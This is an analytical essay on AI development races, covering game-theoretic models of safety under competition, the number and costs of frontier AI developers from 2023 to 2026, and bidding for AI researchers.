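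Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut their precautions sharply when they learn they are close. In one of their calculations, with a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities were more dangerous than private ones only when *m* was above about 6. Publishing capabilities could therefore make a race safer if luck matters enough, but their model has only two competitors and doesn't show how a third would change the result.

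They illustrate these effects with historical cases. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can drive a race, but missile counts don't measure how carefully either country built them.

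A larger gap between competitors is safer in the 2013 model, but it may not always be. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Eoghan Stafford and others in which a larger gap reduces the risk between mild rivals but increases it between bitter ones. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, the lagging state avoids using a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivalry is moderate or the lagging state is not very capable. The effect of an additional contender could therefore depend on how hostile it is as well as how close it is to the leader.

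### Whether losers can cause a disaster

A team that loses the race may still run dangerous tests along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's precautions. This raises the risk from 50 to 75 percent if both count equally, neither state knows its capability, enmity and µ are both 1, and the smallest lead is decisive. Each state's precautions provide only half of the safety it would have if it won, so each has less reason to give up speed for them.

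The 2013 model may therefore understate the danger of having more teams, because it leaves out the accidents that losing teams might cause.

### Races in which developers copy success

Teams in the 2013 model calculate their best choice. The Anh Han and colleagues instead used evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whichever behaviour earns more. In *To regulate or not*, an unsafe developer works faster than a safe one but may lose all its gains in a setback.

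When a very large final prize is close, the outcome depends on the speed advantage of unsafe developers, *v*, and the probability of a setback, *p*. Developers as a group do better by all being safe if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*v*. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*v*). If unsafe developers work one and a half times as fast as safe ones, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers copy unsafe behaviour even though they would all earn more by being safe.

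Adding teams to the race mainly changes the upper threshold. With two teams, this is where safe and unsafe behaviour have the same expected payoff for a team whose rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. With five teams, if every number of unsafe rivals from zero to four is equally likely, the same test raises the threshold from 78 to about 94 percent. The dilemma zone widens because a safe team gets a share of the prize only if all four rivals are also safe.

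Below the lower threshold, Han and colleagues find that unsafe development is better for everyone in the model. But they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, so the result doesn't show that the public would be better off. When the final prize is distant and developers earn mainly from intermediate products, safe behaviour can spread even where risk-taking would earn more. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in those cases.

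In their main model, a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk, so there is no hazard externality. They report that the thresholds for a race with a nearby prize stay the same if the competitors share the damage.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed the same game on networks, where developers compete only with those they are connected to. The results hardly changed when every developer had the same number of connections. Unsafe behaviour became much less common when a few developers had far more connections than the rest. The simulations had 100 to 1,024 developers, but a handful of frontier contenders may have much less opportunity to imitate one another. In later experiments, people or AI models played similar games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*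 (2026) used people.

### The price of computing power

In the 2013 model, teams receive their capability by chance, whereas AI developers buy much of theirs. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance added together. Performance and safety are

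performance = *B* × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = *A* × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β measure how quickly additional computing power improves safety and performance, while *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each. The last exponent, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If θ is negative, for instance because only safe systems perform well in the market, the 2013 assumption that safety always slows a developer down no longer holds.

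For identical developers, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1, and doubling all computing power would worsen the odds by 16 percent at θ = 1.5 but improve them by 19 percent at θ = 0.5. Jensen and colleagues had little evidence about which case is realistic. They cite an experiment in which, as language models grew, their helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates.

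They also considered giving one developer cheaper computing power than its rivals. A large enough discount makes the risk as small as one likes, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to concentrate on safety. A smaller discount can increase the risk. Even helping a developer that worries more about disasters can backfire, since its rival may neglect safety to keep up. The result for large discounts assumes that developers want performance only to win. A developer that wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake might keep hurrying even without serious rivals.

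Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by calculating equilibria for many combinations of values but did not prove them mathematically. They also kept the number of developers fixed. They suggest adding entry and exit to the model, because expensive computing power might keep some firms out of the race.

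## Firms entering frontier AI and the rewards they seek, 2023–2026

Expensive computing power has not kept firms out of AI so far. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of models in use grew from 22 to 453. Few of these developers train models close to the best. The number of contenders depends on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count as one, which matters for both waste and danger.

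### Counting the contenders

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had no close rival. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4 (Korinek and Vipra 2024, *Concentrating Intelligence*). The best models were by then so similar that users comparing two answers would have preferred the top-ranked model's answer to the fourth-ranked model's only about 58 percent of the time.

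GPT-4 is a fixed standard, so the number of developers with models above it tends to grow as the technology spreads. The OECD also counts developers by a moving standard, the best performance available at each price, and that number still rose from 2 to 8 in three years. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, apply the strictest standard and find roughly four firms at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI.

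Scores from the research organisation Epoch AI allow a finer count. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into a single number. Epoch AI reports that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap in points can be converted into months of progress. The table gives the best score for each of nine developers among models released by mid-June 2026.

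| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 5.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7.3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 9.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 10.6 |

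This table shows two contenders at the top, four within six months of the top and nine within a year. Four of the nine are Chinese. Epoch AI found that every record-setting model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, so a six-month cut-off would exclude China.

The index is too imprecise to reliably rank models with close scores. Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores together as new results arrive, and it warns that developers can tune their models to particular tests. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points in the re-estimated scores shown in the table. The uncertainty range for Google's model, 152.5 to 163.0, overlaps those of both leaders.

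The gap between the leading developers may affect danger more than the number of developers does. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the risk is greatest when the top two teams are level. A gap of 0.3 points on the capability index is about a week of progress. But the index covers mainly released models, and each firm knows more about its own unreleased work than about its rivals'.

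### Entrants, exits and the cost of staying in

A well-funded new firm can quickly rank near the top. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked third in user comparisons. Staying there seems harder, since xAI ranks last among the nine developers in the table, although the table uses Epoch's index, which measures something other than user preferences.

Meta, by contrast, has moved away from releasing downloadable models. Its first Llama model was clearly behind the best in February 2023, and Korinek and Vipra think that giving it away was the only way for Meta to matter in the market. Meta kept releasing downloadable Llama models through 2025. In 2026, it launched the more competitive Muse Spark without a downloadable version, according to the November 2026 revision of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

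Other developers merged or gave up their independence. Google combined its in-house laboratory, Google Brain, with DeepMind, which it had bought in 2014. The data company Databricks bought the model developer MosaicML in July 2023. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suggest that these start-ups were responding to rising training costs, which reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support.

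Investors still kept funding new laboratories, though these will be contenders only if they train models close to the best. Mirendil, whose chief executive had co-led a team at Google DeepMind, launched in June 2026 with $200 million and raised another $1 billion five months later (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). Another laboratory had about two dozen staff and nothing to sell when investors valued it at $6 billion (Rojas, 2026, *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*). In December, Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean and three other Google veterans closed a first round of $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which had a founding team of 43 (CNA, *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*).

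Training is the basic fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and a trend of spending on computing power for leading systems tripling each year. If that trend continued, the computing power to train a leading system in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

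A contender has to keep paying this cost because rivals overtake its models within months. Frontier AI therefore resembles Lee and Wilde's patent race, in which firms pay for research until one wins and each firm works faster when a rival joins. But firms pay for data centres in advance, as in Loury's model, where each firm invests less when a rival joins. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology companies made $400 billion in capital investments in 2025 and cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Only part of this spending is a cost of entry, since data centres also serve customers and a start-up can rent computing power from their owners.

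Firms that follow the leaders in AI spend far less than the leaders do. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, which appeared in late 2024 and far outperformed the original GPT-4, a model that had cost more than $100 million. Critics object that the $5 million excludes the research that made the run so cheap. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this, but reply that OpenAI's figure also excludes research and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's run for about the same price.

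They argue that the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves about every eight months, so matching a $100 million model costs about $35 million after one year and $12.5 million after two. They also argue that performance rises slowly with computing power. If doubling performance takes a thousand times as much computing power, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power achieves 79 percent of the leader's performance.

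### Whether being ahead pays

Competitors with similar performance can earn very different amounts. In a winner-take-all market, a singer who is 5 percent better can make all the sales. Finding out whether the rewards of AI depend on rank means checking whether a small lead brings in most of the revenue, and for how long.

Revenue was concentrated at first. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT accounted for 39 percent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's products, which also ran on OpenAI's models, accounted for another 30 percent. Google had 7 percent. OpenAI was then both the first and the best, so its lead could have come from either advantage or both. During 2024, Anthropic and Google each led user comparisons for a while, yet OpenAI kept a large lead in users and revenue. This suggests that being early was worth more than being best in any particular month.

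High market shares also need careful interpretation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can result from efficient firms winning customers, and that a broad total may not match any market in which buyers choose between products. The 2023 shares combine a popular chatbot with office software and services for programmers.

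A lead would be worth more if it reinforced itself. Korinek and Vipra consider several ways this could happen, starting with user data. A popular model gives its developer more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. In the theoretical paper *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), the industry tends towards a single firm, even if nobody behaves anticompetitively, once the strength of this feedback relative to how quickly the data lose their value exceeds a critical ratio. Below that ratio, the market favours competition.

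The paper predicts that developers will cross the threshold as they rely more on human feedback and AI-generated data. Goldstein and Salib expect the opposite, because developers now improve their models mainly by having them attempt problems with checkable answers, in practice environments that engineers build. On their account, user data hardly matter. Korinek and Vipra think user data help but are not the main source of improvement, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can catch up if extra data soon become less useful. The disagreement is about how much an additional user improves the next model, which economic theory cannot settle.

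Customers may find it hard to switch developers even if their data do not improve the developer's models. Xu and colleagues model a company that adapts a developer's model for its own users, and whose costs of doing so fall with experience. If that experience is of little use with a rival's model, switching becomes expensive. When this effect is strong, the developer charges a low fee at first, so that the company gains experience and stays, and earns its return later. But some customers, such as the coding tool Cursor, combine models from several developers.

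AI that helps build AI creates another kind of feedback, because a laboratory whose researchers have better models should make faster progress on the next one. If such tools made the leader's research 10 percent faster than its rivals', its lead would grow by about 1.2 months a year. A lead that grew this slowly could easily disappear if rivals copied the leader's methods. A much larger speed-up might leave rivals permanently behind, in which case Korinek and Vipra expect a monopoly unless progress becomes harder too quickly. Discovery Loop seems to be pursuing this feedback, since it reports having run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents work to improve its models and infrastructure.

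No firm has established a lasting lead so far. After GPT-4 lost first place on Epoch's index in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by mid-2026, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Short leads reduce the value of first place. If first place brought in a hypothetical extra $1 billion a month, holding it for seven weeks would be worth $1.6 billion, compared with $12 billion for the year GPT-4 held it.

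Companies hold the lead longer than individual models do. Epoch's list of record-setting reasoning models begins with o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. All but Gemini are OpenAI's, so two of these four changes replaced one OpenAI model with another. Anthropic regained first place in June 2026 after more than a year without it. The count of 17 changes therefore overstates how often one company displaced another.

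Models that anyone can download also limit what a leader can charge. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. At a rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be closer to seven months. Either way, a leader has less than a year before customers can get a similar model for little more than the cost of running it.

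The OECD's quality-adjusted index of AI prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. This would be stronger evidence against a rank-based prize if costs had not fallen too. A developer may also charge little now to keep customers later, as in Xu and colleagues' model. Customers' total bills may not have fallen, because AI agents process far more text per task than chatbots do.

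The evidence is more consistent with a market in which a few large firms keep many of their customers for some time than with one in which the firm with the best model gets all the rewards. Rewards depend partly on a firm's rank, but its rank in users and reputation matters more than a narrow technical lead.

### Entering for a future prize

Firms may still enter because they expect a winner-take-all market later. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many firms entered, each hoping to outlast the others, and they competed fiercely and lost money for years until one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. The generative AI market was worth only about $3 billion in 2023, too little to justify so many expensive attempts unless firms expected much larger rewards later.

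A valuation gives some idea of those expectations. A $6 billion valuation could reflect a 1 percent chance of becoming a $600 billion company and a 99 percent chance of becoming worthless. The San Francisco laboratory had raised $1 billion, so its investors thought the attempt was worth several times what it had cost. If so, free entry brings in more attempts until the expected value of the next one falls to its cost. But investors seem to be paying for the founders' reputations, which may limit how many laboratories can enter.

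Inflection did not become a leader in frontier AI, but its licensing deal still brought in $650 million. If start-ups can expect a large company to buy their technology or hire their staff, their rewards depend less on rank, but more firms will find it worthwhile to enter.

The future prize may also be small. Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario for 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but compete so hard that they keep only 1 percent as profit. Each would earn $100 billion, about as much as the most profitable technology companies earn today, even though the world economy would be six times as large as it is now. Investors would do poorly, while the public would do very well. If competition continues like this, firms that enter for monopoly profits are making a mistake, though buyers may benefit from their entry.

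Some contenders have aims besides profit. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, reportedly at 100 times the investment for Microsoft's first $1 billion. Anthropic and Discovery Loop are public benefit corporations, which are legally committed to a public purpose as well as to their shareholders. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it lost little by giving Llama away. An organisation with such aims may enter even if it expects to lose money, which the excess-entry theorem does not allow for.

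### Testing the theorem's conditions

Mankiw and Whinston's theorem predicts that too many firms will enter a market when entry has a fixed cost, the price exceeds the cost of serving one more customer, and newcomers reduce their rivals' sales. If the firms' products differ, too few may enter instead.

Goldstein and Salib argue that the fixed costs of frontier AI are small compared with the market. They speculatively put the cost of training GPT-5 at $1 billion, compared with perhaps $5 billion to run OpenAI's models for users and expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. On these rough figures, the $8 billion left after running costs would pay for eight such training runs. If new firms only divided this sum, eight could enter before any lost money, and seven of the runs would be duplicates. Small fixed costs can therefore still lead to large total waste when firms avoid competing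 on price. The figures leave out much of the cost of research. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies are losing money, which they attribute mostly to spending on research and growth.

Evidence that firms can charge a **price above marginal cost** is mixed. The OpenAI figures imply revenue of about two and a half times running costs. But Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that, according to many observers, prices barely covered the cost of running the models. They compared the market to Bertrand competition, in which firms with identical products undercut one another until the price equals marginal cost.

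When price equals marginal cost, business stealing does no harm, but entry can still be wasteful. If products are also identical and marginal cost is constant, an entrant earns nothing to cover its fixed cost and adds nothing for buyers, so its loss and society's loss both equal the full fixed cost. A firm that cared only about current profit would stay out, but one hoping for a future prize might enter anyway. Steady losses could therefore be a sign of excess entry in AI, unless the spending leads to better products later.

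This calculation can greatly understate the value of an early entrant, because the second or third firm may force the price down from the monopoly level. The ninth is less likely to have that effect.

**Business stealing** is hard to observe in a market growing this fast, because a newcomer's rivals can grow and still sell less than they would have without it. The close results in user comparisons suggest that many customers could easily switch, and that newcomers therefore take much of their business from existing firms. Developers also compete for scarce chips. If a newcomer's chips would otherwise have served a rival's customers, the rival's output falls even if no customer chooses to leave.

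Developers' models also differ from one another. Goldstein and Salib note that some users find Claude's personality less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and that one model may write better code while another solves more mathematics problems. Some customers may therefore keep paying for both. Other developers make small models for laptops and phones. But most models still do not support many of the world's languages, according to the OECD. A developer that served those languages would probably take less business from others than another maker of English chatbots would.

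Downloadable models are the clearest case of an entrant creating value it doesn't collect. By August 2026, people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to a report cited by Xu and colleagues. Alibaba earns money from hosting Qwen but cannot charge for everything others build with it. The theorem's tendency towards too many firms is therefore weakest for developers of open models, and there may even be too few of them.

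### What duplicated training buys

The rise from 9 developers to 47 is a poor measure of how much money the industry wastes. If 43 followers each spent $5 million on a training run, the total would be $215 million, less than the cost of a single $1 billion run. Duplicated spending is probably concentrated among the few firms that try to lead.

Goldstein and Salib think the waste will shrink because training costs fall so fast. They compare AI with a railway whose track becomes half as expensive to lay every eight months, so that a second line soon costs little. But this comparison applies only to matching an old model. Firms at the frontier pay for a larger training run each year, and according to Korinek and Vipra's figures, spending on such runs is tripling annually.

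Some of what AI developers spend may be a transfer to suppliers rather than waste. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for AI chips in 2023, and its chip prices include a large profit. If a developer pays $300 million for computing power that cost $100 million to supply, society has used up $100 million of resources, and the other $200 million has moved from the developer's investors to its suppliers. The same applies to some of the pay of scarce researchers, although the chips and researchers may still have had better uses elsewhere.

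Lower prices raise total surplus only if people use more AI as a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight firms each spend $1 billion on a run when one run would have served them all, so $7 billion is wasted. Suppose also that competition cuts the price of a unit of AI use from $10 to $4, that each unit costs $3 to supply, and that use rises from 1 billion to 3 billion units. Buyers save $6 billion on the units they would have bought anyway, but sellers lose the same amount in profit. Buyers value the extra 2 billion units at $7 each on average, $4 more than they cost to supply, so the gain from them is $8 billion, slightly more than the $7 billion wasted.

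This comparison favours competition over monopoly, but the total gain from competition doesn't show whether the last few of the eight firms were worthwhile. If three had been enough to bring the price down to $4, the other five would have added $5 billion of cost and no benefit.

Research may be a better justification for having many contenders. Even leading experts disagree about how to improve AI, and Goldstein and Salib argue that the only way to find out is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. They also read the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, as showing that innovation is greatest when firms face some competition but can still profit from being ahead. They think a market with about four leaders and cheap followers close behind may be near this point, so that innovation outweighs the duplicated investment.

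Their argument is convincing only to the extent that the bets differ. Eight companies training similar models by similar methods are mostly making the same bet, and the public gains little from the repetition. The public also benefits more when companies publish their methods. DeepSeek's paper on V3 let other developers use its methods, and DeepSeek could not charge them for it. But Korinek and Vipra report that laboratories shared their designs quite freely before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and became more secretive as competition grew. More contenders may therefore produce more findings in total, while each publishes fewer of its own.

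### Whether there are too many firms

To show excess entry, economists would need to know what each developer spends, what its models cost to run, and how much its rivals would have sold without it. The OECD says that even market shares are difficult to obtain. Developers seldom publish the cost of a training run, and the revenue and running-cost figures above are partly estimates. These data are not enough to determine whether frontier AI has too many firms.

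Most of the published debate is about the fear of too few firms. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip towards one firm, and the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If they are right about costs, every firm after the first duplicates spending, which is the premise of the excess-entry argument. They still want competition, because a monopolist could raise prices and, in Korinek and Vipra's view, might gain unprecedented power.

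Goldstein and Salib argue that AI is not a natural monopoly because low-cost followers keep entering the market and products differ. Their argument is persuasive for models slightly behind the best, where entry costs are low. It is weaker for the most advanced models, where costs are still rising and a laboratory that used AI to speed up its own research might one day move far ahead of its rivals.

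An industry can also have too many firms now and too few later, as happened with digital platforms. Korinek and Vipra find it unclear whether the cost of competing or the expected profits will grow faster. If costs grow faster, more developers will leave, as Inflection and Adept did, and the remaining firms will face less price competition. The money spent on training by those that left will be lost, except to the extent that the rest of the industry learned from their research.

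## The competition for AI researchers, 2023–2026

A company entering frontier AI can order chips from a supplier, but it has to hire most of its senior researchers away from other companies. Perhaps only a few hundred people can build the most advanced systems, according to a Euronews report relayed in tportal's *Ova industrija stvorila je tržište rada kakvo Silicijska dolina nije vidjela*. Frank and Cook's overcrowding argument applies directly to whether AI attracts too many researchers, which is a question about waste. Researchers' moves between firms can also affect danger by creating new contenders and narrowing the gaps between existing ones.

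### What companies have offered

The best-documented figure is OpenAI's average stock award, which was $1.5 million per employee in 2025, or about $6 billion in total for roughly 4,000 employees. The Wall Street Journal found this in financial documents, according to Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*. The average award was 34 times that at similar technology companies in the year before they went public. A few very large awards may have raised OpenAI's average.

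The more famous figures are less certain. Fortune (2025) reports that in June 2025, while Meta was recruiting for a new "superintelligence" laboratory, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that $100 million was some recruits' total compensation offer, not a signing bonus, according to a Wired report summarised in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. The Decoder reports that Lucas Beyer, whom Meta hired from OpenAI with two colleagues, denied receiving such a bonus. People on both sides agree that Meta made some very large offers, but disagree about whether they included $100 million signing bonuses.

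Press reports give still larger figures, which the companies have not publicly confirmed. Bloomberg put the package for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models, at $200 million over several years. Wired, as quoted in Siegler's *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*, reported at least ten offers to OpenAI staff, worth up to $300 million over four years. Someone who accepts an offer but leaves early may never collect most of the money. Median pay for a research scientist at Meta was about $400,000, according to Fortune.

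In China, top specialists earn up to 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Pay has also risen for beginners. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, which is based largely on interviews with recruiters and employees, reports that doctoral interns doing core AI work at the largest companies can earn 5,000 yuan a day, whereas the average two years earlier was 10,000 yuan a month. Intern pay at this level probably influences more career choices than a handful of $100 million packages, because many more students can hope to receive it.

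### Whether pay depends on rank

*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (Epoch AI, 2026) argues that a small advantage in ability would be enough to explain why some researchers are paid far more than others, though the highest-paid may also be far more productive. One researcher's improvement to a model can reach all of its users, and laboratories have only enough computing power for a limited number of large experiments. If a laboratory can run ten, a very good researcher might learn something from two of them and a star from three. Hiring a second very good researcher may not help, because she would learn from the same two. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has no good way to measure researchers' quality, so it cannot say how much of the pay gap comes from rank rather than from large differences in ability.

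Miserocchi, Noray and Wu found better evidence among younger researchers in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (2026). They studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations between 2017 and 2020. The conference publishes its referees' scores, so they could compare accepted and rejected authors whose papers had similar scores. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology firms by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. For papers near the cutoff, acceptance is partly luck, so two equally able people can end up in different careers. But the effect is modest, and a researcher's prospects evidently depend mostly on other things.

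### Bidding for the same people

OpenAI hired Beyer and his two colleagues from Google DeepMind, and Meta then hired them from OpenAI. Neither move increased the number of researchers in the industry. Over one year, Meta recruited 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to People in AI figures cited in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮, 2026).

The same essay argues that companies base their bids for a researcher on what they would lose if a rival hired that person. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $10 million to whichever of two laboratories employs her, and her employer also takes $20 million of business from the other. A laboratory gains $30 million if it hires her and loses $20 million if its rival does, so each would bid up to $50 million, the difference between the two outcomes.

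If the bidding reaches that level, she receives five times what her work is worth. The winning and losing laboratories each end up $20 million worse off than if she had never been available. Her gain minus their combined losses is $10 million, the value of her work. The rest of her pay is a transfer from the laboratories' owners and uses up no resources.

The bidding has a social cost if it draws her away from other valuable work. If she had been doing medical research worth $15 million to patients, her move would leave society $5 million worse off. The loss would be the same if the laboratory had paid her only $1 million. A report of a huge pay package therefore reveals little about waste unless it also describes what the person would have done in her previous job.

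### What researchers would have done elsewhere

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, explain why pay can lead able people to the wrong occupation. People who could succeed in many fields choose the one where being slightly better pays most. How much it pays depends on the size of the market, how widely one person can apply her ability, and how much of the resulting profit she can keep, none of which is the same as her value to society.

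In their model of two sectors, the most able person running a firm in each sector sets the rate at which its technology improves, and everyone else there copies the improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most able person would raise productivity by 5 percent a year, the second by 4.8 percent, and so on down to 3 percent for the eleventh. If the first ten all choose AI because it pays best, the eleventh leads the other sector, and its productivity grows by 3 percent a year. Moving the second person there would not slow AI's growth, and after ten years the other sector would be 19 percent more productive than it would have been without the move.

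Research depends on more than one person. Murphy and colleagues accept that able people may achieve more together, and that the loss is smaller if people have aptitudes for particular fields. But they see no reason why the highest-paying sector should attract exactly as many people as teamwork requires.

The statistical evidence in "The Allocation of Talent" is weaker than its argument. In 91 countries between 1970 and 1985, growth was about 0.5 percentage points a year higher where engineering's share of university students was 10 points higher. It was 0.3 points lower where law's share was 10 points higher, though that difference could be due to chance. The association with engineering disappeared in this sample after accounting for investment, schooling, government spending and political instability. The paper also uses law as a stand-in for rent seeking, meaning work that mainly takes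 wealth from others. AI researchers create something new, so the paper's argument about able people crowding into one productive sector is more relevant to them.

AI researchers were leaving universities for industry long before 2023. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched publications to US Census records for 42,000 AI researchers and found that the share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. Between 2001 and 2021, the annual earnings needed to reach the top 1 percent in industry more than tripled to $1.9 million in 2015 dollars, while the academic threshold rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Three years after leaving for industry, researchers published about 64 percent fewer papers than would be expected from similar researchers who moved between universities, and obtained about six times as many patents.

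Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to the six large firms reduce the number of published papers by about 1,050 in AI and 1,978 in other areas of computer science each year. The estimate could be too high if researchers published unusually many papers to attract an offer, or too low if their output would have kept growing. Some of the missing papers may also reflect research that firms used but didn't publish. Two-thirds of the missing papers are outside AI. Among the researchers who moved, highly cited work increased in AI and declined in other areas, which is consistent with much of the loss falling on other fields.

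Newer data don't show that universities are losing a growing share of new AI PhDs to industry. In 2024, about 63 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry and 32 percent to academia, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the number of new PhDs had grown by 22 percent since 2022, that industry's share had stayed flat, and that academia had received all of the growth. The last two claims are not quite consistent, since a flat share of a larger total means that industry's intake also grew, but neither suggests that industry's share rose. The figures also don't count professors who leave later.

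The competition for researchers would add most to the danger from AI if it drew people out of safety research. About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 of them on technical problems, according to a rough count based largely on organisations' staff pages. If 60 of those 600 moved to making models more capable, technical safety research would lose a tenth of its staff, while a company the size of OpenAI would grow by 1.5 percent.

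There is little sign of such a decline so far. Safety research made up an estimated 0.3 percent of the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3 percent of those accepted by mid-2026, based on an AI model's classification of titles and abstracts. Many safety researchers also work inside frontier companies, so joining one doesn't necessarily mean leaving safety research. Safety research might still have grown faster if other AI work had paid less.

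### How departures create contenders

Murphy and colleagues observe that starting a company is the most direct way for talented people to keep the returns on their ability. An employer may struggle to tell who deserves credit for a large team's work. If a well-known researcher leaves to start a company, investors can put a price on her reputation.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now one of the leading contenders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Investors valued it at about $32 billion in 2025, before it had a commercial product. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab, whose valuation reportedly passed $5 billion soon afterwards. These valuations estimate what the whole companies are worth, and investors put in much less. Even so, Discovery Loop, the laboratory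 started by former Google staff, raised about $28 million per founding team member in its first round.

The possibility of such sums also raises what existing companies must pay to keep researchers. The higher pay adds to the fixed cost of competing, which could deter some entrants. Competition for researchers can therefore both create contenders and push others out.

Most departures don't lead to a new contender. In China, more than 100 senior engineers and executives left the largest internet companies within a year, but many joined competitors or started firms that apply AI to a particular industry. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks that only about a dozen Chinese companies can keep spending heavily on training new models, and that the number of teams trying is falling. Akcigit and colleagues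 likewise found that large, established firms accounted for the entire increase in young academics leaving for industry after 2017, although their data end in 2021.

Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them. Chinese engineers call this knowledge a "recipe". It includes how large to make a model, how to mix its training data, and which approaches have already failed. According to 华尔街见闻, Zhou Chang's move from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024 quickly improved ByteDance's models for images and video. A researcher who helped build Zhipu's GLM-4.5 later joined Moonshot and worked on its models' coding abilities, which were one of Zhipu's strengths. These accounts come from people in the industry and don't separate one person's contribution from the companies' other work.

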